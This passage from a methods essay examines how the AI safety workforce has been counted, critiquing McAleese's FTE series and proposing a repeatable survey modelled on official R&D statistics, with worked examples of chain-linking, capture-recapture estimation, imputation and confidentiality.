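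The list implies 605 technical FTEs in 2024, if organisations that closed that year are counted, and 604 in 2025, the latest year. Five new organisations added 24 FTEs and three closures removed 25. Because the series holds each organisation's size constant, it would show the same totals even if every other organisation had doubled its staff in 2025.

BLS once made a similar assumption to produce figures faster. For the first three quarters of 2011, it multiplied up-to-date employment by each establishment's green share of revenue from 2010, and called the results preliminary and experimental. BLS at least had new employment figures, while the only evidence of change in McAleese's list is its founding and closing dates.

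### Why a straight line has no percentage growth rate

The non-technical growth rate of about 30% has a different problem. McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well, but linear growth has no constant percentage rate. It adds the same number of people every year, which is a shrinking share of a growing total.

The published table lists 10 non-technical FTEs in 2010 and 489 in 2025. A straight line between them adds about 32 FTEs a year, which more than quadruples the total in the first year but raises it by only 7% in the last.

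The 30% figure seems to come from compounding, since 10 FTEs growing 30% a year for 15 years gives about 500. If so, it depends heavily on the starting number. All 10 FTEs in 2010 are DeepMind's, because the list projects DeepMind's present governance staff back to the company's first year. If DeepMind had only one such person in 2010, the rate would be 51%. From 2020 to 2025, when the totals are larger and one entry matters less, the table implies growth of about 17% a year.

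A compiler who fits a straight line should report how many people the field adds each year. A percentage is also useful if the report states the years it covers.

### Organisations that close or turn up late

A compiler who starts from today's organisations can easily miss the ones that have closed. If the invented field had included a third organisation, which had 20 staff in 2020 and closed in 2022, the constant-size total would have fallen from 70 to 60. Leaving out that organisation would make a decline of 3% a year look like growth of 4% a year.

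McAleese's technical list includes three closed organisations, but the non-technical table has no column for closures. A recorded closure can also reflect a change in an organisation's work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical entry ends in 2024, and a non-technical entry for its advocacy begins the same year. Its staff may have moved from one list to the other without changing employer.

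Organisations discovered late have the opposite effect, because adding them raises past totals. When a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed missing organisations, McAleese replied that the search had not found them and promised to add them. An organisation that started in 2018 but is first listed in 2025 adds its full present size to the total for every year since 2018.

The technical table is in order of founding date until the last nine rows, which look like later additions. These rows raise the 2025 total by 11%, from 544 to 604, but the 2020 total by 31%, from 118 to 154. Including them therefore lowers measured growth over the five years from about 36% a year to 31%.

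Another commenter noticed that the new totals for past years were consistently higher than the old ones. For 2016, the 2022 analysis listed fewer than 50 technical researchers, and the new one listed more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if each count misses people whom later counts find, the true total is probably 50% to 100% higher than the current one. That would put the whole field at 1,650 to 2,200 FTEs instead of 1,100.

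The general point is sound, but the evidence doesn't support the size of the correction. McAleese replied that the new analysis included more organisations and also changed the assumption about their past sizes. With the old straight-line assumption, the new list gives only about 34 FTEs for 2016, so the new assumption is enough to explain the whole increase for that year. The count may still be too low, but we can't tell by how much from these revisions.

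The same problem arises when comparing forecasts with the new total. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 20% below that total. Some of the gap may be due to faster growth than the model predicted, and some may come from organisations missing from the earlier list.

### Repairing a broken series

The most direct remedy is a matched sample, which compares the same organisations in both years. BLS divided its sample into three panels and kept two of them for the next survey. The standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, was about 34,000 jobs for the total. For the change between years, it would have been about 48,000 with two independent samples, but the overlap reduced it to 36,000.

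A matched sample alone misses organisations that open or close, which is a serious fault in a young field. An AI safety count could use a matched sample to measure hiring at existing organisations, then add the staff of new organisations and subtract the staff of closed ones. The three figures would show whether the field was growing through recruitment at existing organisations or through new ones.

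If the definition has to change, the compiler can measure one year under both the old and new definitions. Chain-linking then joins the two series by multiplying their growth rates. In this invented example, 2026 is the overlap year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 400 | 480 | |
| New definition | | 600 | 690 |

The field grew 20% under the old definition and then 15% under the new one. Chain-linking gives 1.20 × 1.15 = 1.38, or growth of 38% over two years. Comparing the final count of 690 directly with the initial count of 400 would give 72.5%, which includes the increase caused by widening the definition.

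Chain-linking assumes that the newly included work grew as fast as the rest before the overlap year. In the example, the new definition adds 120 people in 2026. If employers hired all of them that year, the field grew 50% from 2025 to 2026, not 20%. Recalculating the earlier year, as BLS did for 2010, avoids this assumption, but the compiler needs records from that year detailed enough to reclassify the work.

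Spending figures also need correcting for price changes. ONS doesn't adjust the turnover of low-carbon businesses for inflation, and that turnover rose 11.8% in 2024 while employment fell 4.1%. A deflator is a price index used to remove the effect of price changes. For safety research, a pay deflator should track pay for the same kind of job at the same level, because average pay also rises when an organisation hires more senior people.

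Computing needs its own deflator. Suppose spending on safety pay rises from $80 million to $120 million while pay for the same jobs rises 25%, and spending on computing rises from $20 million to $30 million while its price falls 25%. At the first year's prices, the second year's spending is $96 million on pay and $40 million on computing. Total spending rose 50%, but the amount of labour and computing it buys rose only 36%.

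Finally, compilers should save a dated copy of every release. Circular Online's *Rise in UK green jobs driven by waste and renewable energy sectors* reported, using the July 2025 ONS bulletin, that green jobs had grown 34.6% since 2015, from 513,300 FTEs. The same bulletin now gives 510,000 for 2015 and growth of 35.5%. ONS has corrected its 2024 bulletin for data-processing mistakes in the 2015 figures, and the 2025 bulletin probably had the same fault. Without the news report, a reader would struggle to discover that the figures had changed.

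McAleese's tables have changed since publication too. The total under the technical table is 645 FTEs, but the entries add up to 629. A saved copy of each version would show which entries changed and when.

### Does capability research grow faster?

One reader of the 2025 count thought technical safety research was growing more slowly (21% a year) than research on making AI more capable (30–40%). For the higher figure, the reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and a doubling of machine-learning papers roughly every two years.

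This compares average growth in safety since 2010 with more recent growth in capability research. From 2020 to 2025, McAleese's list gives safety growth of 31% or 50%, depending on how organisations grew, so the comparison can't show that safety grew more slowly. OpenAI's total headcount is also a poor measure of capability research because it includes sales and legal staff.

Papers allow a fairer comparison because each has a publication date, and researchers can apply one definition to every year. Silva did this for ten conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition and found about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, as their share rose from about 9% of papers to 12%. The table shows approximate annual growth rates calculated from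 both studies.

| Papers | Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, Silva | 2020–2025 | 107% |
| Safety and ethics together, Silva | 2020–2025 | 48% |
| All papers, Silva | 2020–2025 | 24% |
| Safety, *Brainrot* | 2022–2025 | 49% |
| All papers, *Brainrot* | 2022–2025 | 36% |
| Generative AI, *Brainrot* | 2022–2025 | 115% |

Published safety research has therefore grown faster than AI research as a whole, under both narrow and broader definitions. It has grown more slowly than "capability research" only if that term means research on generative AI, which went from about 900 papers to 9,000 in three years. Even that comparison is rough, because some of those papers are about safety and many others apply existing models without making them more capable.

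None of these rates can be used to measure growth in the workforce. Safety papers started from a very low number in Silva's data, and researchers may now use the term "safety" for work they would once have called something else. Paper counts could also miss growth in AI companies' unpublished capability research. Olson's count of safety staff at four AI companies could become a first measurement of workforce growth if someone repeated it with the same definition and also counted the companies' other researchers.

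## Building an estimate that can be repeated

Nobody could repeat McAleese's 2025 count exactly, because the size of each organisation was an intuitive guess. Another compiler looking at the same web pages might guess 20 people where McAleese guessed 30, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A repeatable count needs written rules, which a statistician would apply in this order:

1. Build a register of organisations that do, or may do, AI safety work.
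2. Send them a short questionnaire.
3. Check the answers and query the odd ones.
4. Estimate figures for organisations that didn't reply.
5. Publish a table that shows how much of the total is estimated.
6. State in advance when and why published figures will change.

The American survey of business R&D is a useful model. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs it with the US Census Bureau, and predecessor surveys go back to 1953.

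### The register

For its 2023 survey, NCSES divided 1,157,000 companies from the Census Bureau's business register into two groups. About 32,000 had reported R&D before, and nobody knew whether the other 1,125,000 did any. NCSES surveyed roughly two in three of the first group and one in 45 of the second.

An AI safety register could start with the organisations on existing lists and add likely candidates, such as computer science departments, security firms and AI companies with no known safety team. It should include every large AI company. NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* reports that, of the businesses with at least ten employees that performed or funded AI R&D in 2021, 12% had 250 or more employees, but these did 89% of the work. If safety research is similarly concentrated, leaving out one big company could lower the estimate more than leaving out fifty small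 ones.

The OECD wants each institution to appear only once when statisticians combine lists. This takes some care because organisations merge and change their names. NCSES found that 100 large R&D performers from its 2022 sample were missing from the 2023 register, mainly because mergers and other changes had given them new identification numbers. It added them back. A compiler with a few hundred organisations could do the same by comparing each year's register with the previous year's and finding out what happened to every name that disappeared.

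### What two lists both miss

A compiler can estimate how many organisations are missing from the register by comparing two lists that different people made independently. Suppose one list has 70 organisations, the other has 60, and 42 appear on both. The first list contains 42 of the 60 organisations on the second, or 70%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, it contains 70% of the whole field, which must therefore have 100 organisations:

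estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both = (70 × 60) / 42 = 100

Together the lists contain 70 + 60 − 42 = 88 organisations, so about 12 are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Chance affects the overlap, and in this example the 95% confidence interval for the total number of organisations is roughly 90 to 110.

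The method fails if one compiler copies from the other. The table shows what happens if the second compiler finds 60 organisations independently and then adds some from the first list.

| Organisations copied | Second list | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42 | 100 |
| 14 | 74 | 56 | 92.5 |
| 28 | 88 | 70 | 88 |

Copying from one list to the other increases the overlap without adding any new organisations, so the estimate comes out too low. If the second compiler copies all 28 organisations that were only on the first list, the formula gives 88, which is the number the two compilers found between them and leaves out the 12 that neither found.

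Even compilers who never see each other's work tend to find the same well-known organisations. Suppose the field has 60 well-known organisations and 40 obscure ones, and each compiler finds 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Each list then has 70 names, and on average 55 are on both. The estimate is 70 × 70 / 55, or about 89, but the true total is 100. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the right answer, if the compiler could tell which organisations were well known.

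Some errors make the estimate too high. If two organisations have different names on the two lists and the compiler doesn't notice, the overlap falls from 42 to 40 and the estimate rises to 105. The overlap also falls, and the estimate rises, if one list covers mainly charities and the other mainly university groups.

For AI safety, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because compilers can read each other's lists and probably use many of the same sources. A list of grant recipients and a list of author affiliations on safety papers would be a better pair than two general directories. The method estimates the number of organisations, not the number of staff, and the organisations missing from the lists are probably small.

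### Six questions

The OECD recommends keeping the questionnaire as short as possible and testing it on respondents first. It also proposes standard items for business surveys in *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual*, a voluntary guide that it says may be useful to academics too. The questions in the American business survey, whose results appear in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*, already cover much of what an AI safety survey needs. The draft below adapts them, and every question refers to the past calendar year.

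1. Did your organisation carry out any AI safety research, or any other AI safety work, such as routine testing or monitoring?
2. How many people were doing each kind of work on 31 December? Please count employees and agency staff separately.
3. How many full-time equivalents did each kind of work take? Please give separate figures for full-time employees who did nothing else, full-time employees who also did other work, and part-time employees.
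4. How much did your organisation spend on safety research that it carried out itself? Please separate pay, shares, computing and other costs.
5. Who paid for that research, and which other organisations did you pay to do safety research? Please give the amounts.
6. Which of the people you counted also worked for another organisation or were hosted by one? Please name the organisation and give the hours they worked on your projects.

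Definitions and examples of what to leave out should appear beside each question. The fifth answer lets the compiler add up money by performer, and the sixth lets the compiler avoid double-counting people whom two organisations report.

The third question follows the American survey, which counts people who divide their time separately from dedicated staff. NCSES estimated that American businesses had 1,951,000 FTEs of R&D in 2023, of which full-time employees who also did other work contributed 229,000, or about 12%. Without a separate line for these people, some companies would probably forget to count them.

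At a large company, no single person is likely to know all the answers. The research manager knows which projects qualify, the personnel department knows how many people work there, and the finance department knows the costs. NCSES sends its questionnaire to one coordinator and groups the questions so the coordinator can pass each section to the right department. It also gives companies with less than $1 million of R&D a shorter version of some sections. An AI safety survey could ask an organisation with five staff only the first three questions and the sixth.

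The wording of the questions can vary as long as the answers are comparable. In 2019, for example, Statistics Canada used one questionnaire for businesses and industrial non-profits and another for private non-profit organisations.

The compiler might also ask how much each organisation has budgeted for safety research next year. The OECD recommends asking for spending plans but not planned staff numbers, which have proved unreliable.

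### Reminders and checks

Collecting survey responses takes months. When BLS ran its first survey of green goods and services, it sent a second form six weeks after the first and a third to some employers after twelve. By week 12, only 32% of employers had replied. BLS then telephoned the rest for five months, which raised the response rate to 70.6%. In the second survey, it started calling earlier and added an online form, which raised the response rate to 74.1% and shortened collection by three months. An AI safety survey would have far fewer organisations to contact, so its staff could telephone all of them in the first few weeks.

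The share of organisations that reply to a survey matters less than the share of all the work that those organisations do. In 2023, 71% of companies answered the American R&D survey, but NCSES estimates that among companies with a record of R&D, respondents accounted for 94% of the R&D.

NCSES runs several hundred automatic checks on the answers, about two thirds of which test for arithmetic errors and contradictions. A dozen could be enough for an AI safety survey. The people running it should query any organisation that reports more FTEs than people, more safety staff than total staff, an unusually high cost per FTE, or a total that has doubled since last year. The OECD suggests concentrating on the organisations that contribute most to the result.

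An answer of zero can be wrong too. NCSES's experts noticed that some companies they expected to do a lot of R&D had reported little or none. Some of these companies did research for customers and recorded it as a cost of sales. NCSES asked the largest of the companies to submit their answers again. A firm that develops safety tests for AI companies could leave out its research for the same reason.

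### Organisations that don't reply

Statisticians fill in missing answers by imputation, which means estimating each one by a fixed rule. The OECD prefers rules that use the non-responding organisation's own data. For example, if a non-profit reported 10 FTEs last year and similar organisations have since grown 20%, the compiler would enter 12.

The compiler needs another rule for organisations that have never replied. Suppose 20 such organisations list 100 people in total on their websites, and organisations that did reply report 0.8 FTEs of safety research for every person listed. The compiler would enter 80 FTEs for the 20 organisations. To test the rule, the compiler could persuade a few of the 20 to answer by telephone and compare their answers with the estimates.

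The published table should identify every imputed figure. NCSES marks a figure if imputation and the extra weight given to companies that replied together account for more than half of it. It marks its 2023 estimate that companies spent $62.4 billion of their own money on AI research they carried out themselves in the United States.

Without such marks, readers can mistake a small sampling error for accuracy. For total business R&D in 2023, the standard error was 0.27% of the estimate, but according to NCSES, only 70% of that estimate was based on companies' answers or equally good data.

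### From answers to a total

Suppose the two lists contain 88 organisations, including eight that are AI companies, universities or government institutes. The compiler surveys those eight separately, which leaves 80 specialist organisations. Sixty of these report a total of 480 FTEs of safety research, and the compiler assigns the imputed average of four FTEs to each of the 20 that don't reply. At the universities, 300 people do some safety research, spending an average of 35% of a full-time year on it.

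| Group | Calculation | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist organisations that replied | Reported | 480 |
| Specialist organisations that did not | 20 × 4 | 80 |
| AI companies | Reported | 500 |
| Universities | 300 × 0.35 | 105 |
| Government | Reported | 150 |
| Work that two organisations both reported | From question 6 | −45 |
| Total | | 1,270 |

The 45 FTEs are mostly fellows counted by both a training programme and a host organisation. The same steps would give a second total for other safety work.

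The imputed average and the universities' 35% are the two weakest numbers. The 60 organisations that replied average eight FTEs each, so eight is a reasonable upper figure for the others. The next table shows the total for different values of both assumptions.

| FTEs at each organisation that didn't reply | Universities at 20% | Universities at 35% | Universities at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,185 | 1,230 | 1,275 |
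| 4 | 1,225 | 1,270 | 1,315 |
| 8 | 1,305 | 1,350 | 1,395 |

The compiler could therefore publish 1,270 with a range of 1,185 to 1,395. The range shows the effect of only two assumptions, so it is not a confidence interval. Adding the 12 organisations that are probably on neither list, at four FTEs each, would raise the total by 48. If the AI companies had interpreted the definition too broadly and their true figure was 400, the total would fall by 100, more than either assumption can lower it.

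### Confidentiality and revisions

AI companies may not want competitors to know how many safety researchers they have. If only two companies report, with 300 and 200 FTEs, publishing their total of 500 lets each work out the other's figure by subtraction.

If the compiler left the company line out of the table, a reader could still subtract the other lines from 1,270 and get 500. To protect the two companies, the compiler would have to combine them with another group, for instance by publishing 1,060 for companies and specialist organisations together. That would hide one of the figures readers most want to see, so it would be better to ask the companies for permission to publish their answers.

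US law keeps answers to the business R&D survey confidential, but NCSES explains that researchers can apply to use them in secure data centres. An AI safety survey could similarly let a few outside researchers check the calculations under a confidentiality agreement.

The compiler should also publish a revision policy before the first results. The policy might schedule a first estimate for June and a final one a year later, with late replies replacing imputed figures. It should also cover what happens if a company finds errors in its earlier answers. This happened in the 2023 American survey, when some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. NCSES says this lowered the 2023 total by a meaningful amount but that it will not revise earlier years, so figures from before and after the change are not fully comparable. Because there are only a few large AI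 companies, an AI safety compiler could ask each one to correct the previous year's figures as well.

### Grants, accounts and legal disclosures

Public records can fill some gaps in a survey, but none of them measures the AI safety workforce directly.

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Staff time and spending by purpose | Organisations can refuse to answer |
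| Grant databases | Names of recipients and amounts committed | They omit research that companies pay for themselves |
| Charity accounts | Total spending, and often total staff | They rarely separate safety from other work and appear months late |
| Disclosures under AI laws | Safety policies, risk assessments and serious incidents | They don't give safety staff or budgets |

Grant databases are most useful for building the register, while charity accounts are better for checking answers and imputing missing ones. If a charity that works only on AI safety reports 30 FTEs in the survey but its accounts show 12 employees, the compiler should ask why. Small projects that operate under another charity's legal umbrella may have no accounts of their own.

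The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some AI developers to disclose information about safety, but none appears to require figures for safety staff or spending. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, because companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing. The code does not specify how much is enough or require companies to publish the amounts. The Californian disclosures could still help with the register, since large developers have to describe how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

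### Checking the total from the top down

A compiler can also start from a known total and estimate what share of it belongs to the field. In Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper, this method gives an estimate of AI investment in the EU. It takes official totals for ten kinds of spending, including R&D, software and the pay of computing specialists, and multiplies each by an AI share:

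AI investment = sum of (total spending on each item × AI share of that item)

For R&D, the AI share is the average of the shares of a country's patents and scientific publications that involve AI. In Germany, 2.5% of patents and 15.1% of publications involved AI, for an average of 8.8%. The estimate of €10.8 billion for German AI research implies total R&D of about €123 billion. Using patents alone would give about €3 billion, and publications alone nearly €19 billion.

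The method gives odd results where a country has few patents. Lithuania had more AI patents than computing and communications patents in 2021, because the two categories are defined separately. Its AI share of software spending was therefore 133%, which makes the estimate of AI investment in software larger than the country's total. Slovenia had no AI patents and no university places that counted towards AI specialists, so its estimated AI investment from all sources was only €69 million.

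For the whole EU, Fonteneau and colleagues estimate €257 billion in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Changing several of the AI shares lowered the total by only 6%, although it changed some countries' figures a lot. The choice of definition affects the total far more. An earlier European Commission estimate for 2020 was between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* points out that the EU's target was €20 billion a year by 2030, so the new estimate is nearly 13 times the target. The target presumably covers a narrower kind of investment.

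A similar calculation could test the invented total of 1,270. If the country had 20,000 FTEs of AI research, and studies of published papers estimated safety's share at 2% to 8%, the top-down estimate would be 400 to 1,600. The total of 1,270 fits that range, but so would 500. The check could only catch a large error, such as a total of 5,000 that resulted from a company reporting all its engineers as safety staff. The check is also useless if the safety share comes from the survey itself.

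Better totals may come from national accounts. The international rules adopted in 2025 list AI as an asset for the first time, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national figures by 2029 or 2030. Those figures will cover investment in AI systems, so compilers will still need R&D surveys to measure research.

### Who could run the survey

A national statistics office has the strongest legal powers. Companies must answer the American R&D survey, which already asks how much of their research is about AI. NCSES could add a question about how much of that AI research is about safety. But the survey covers only businesses with at least ten employees, so it would miss universities, government institutes and charities. The AI question already needs a lot of imputation, and companies would probably find the safety question harder to answer.

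Universities and international bodies can survey every kind of employer, but they would have to rely on voluntary answers. The OECD says that such organisations benefit from following official survey practices, although limited money and legal powers can make this difficult.

An independent research group with money from several funders seems the best choice to produce the estimate. A government AI safety institute knows the field well, but it would be counting its own staff and perhaps the researchers it funds. A large foundation could get most of its grantees to reply, but they might tell it what they thought it wanted to hear. A statistics office could review the research group's methods, and the group should not share individual answers with its funders.

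### Reasons to misreport

A charity that gains from a low total for the field can still gain by overstating its own figures, because donors may then think it is larger than it is. An AI company may exaggerate its figures to persuade regulators that it takes safety seriously.

Respondents can make errors unintentionally. The companies that removed spending that did not qualify from their 2023 answers had been reporting it in a compulsory survey with detailed instructions. Anyone running a new voluntary survey should expect at least as much confusion.

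If organizations start exaggerating their staff numbers after the first survey, the result can look like growth. Suppose the AI companies have 400 FTEs in both years but report 400 in the first and 500 in the second. If nothing else changes, the field's reported total rises from 1,170 to 1,270, or 8.5%.

Keeping individual answers confidential reduces the temptation to exaggerate, because a company gains little publicity from an unpublished number. But it also prevents employees and journalists from challenging a false answer. The compiler could make up for this by asking each large company for a list of its safety projects and checking a few of them against staff records. The survey should not rank companies by the size of their safety teams, since a ranking would favor those that interpret the definition most generously.

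### What ends a series

Congress first funded the US green-jobs surveys in fiscal year 2010, and the 2013 spending cuts ended them. According to Ballotpedia's *Green jobs*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also stopped funding data on green wages and information on green careers.

The main survey, of green goods and services, had produced figures for only two years, enough for only one growth rate. Its second round was faster than the first and got more replies, so poor performance doesn't explain the decision to cut the programme. The programme was new and had its own funding, which probably made it easier to cut than an older survey that many people relied on.

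The American business R&D survey has run since 1953 under four names. To limit the work for companies, NCSES asks some questions only in odd years and others only in even years. An AI safety survey could similarly ask about staff every year and about spending every other year. Securing money for at least three rounds before starting would be sensible, since it takes that many to see whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

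A voluntary series can also break when one large respondent withdraws. If a company with 200 of the 500 company FTEs stopped answering, the compiler could impute its figure for a year, but the estimate would become less reliable each year after that. The compiler could then publish a second series that leaves the company out of every year, so readers could still measure growth at the other companies.

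A small survey may also depend on one person. If that person leaves and nobody else has the register, the questionnaire and the imputation rules, a successor will have to start a new series. The compiler should publish the rules and leave a copy of the confidential register with an institution that could continue the work.
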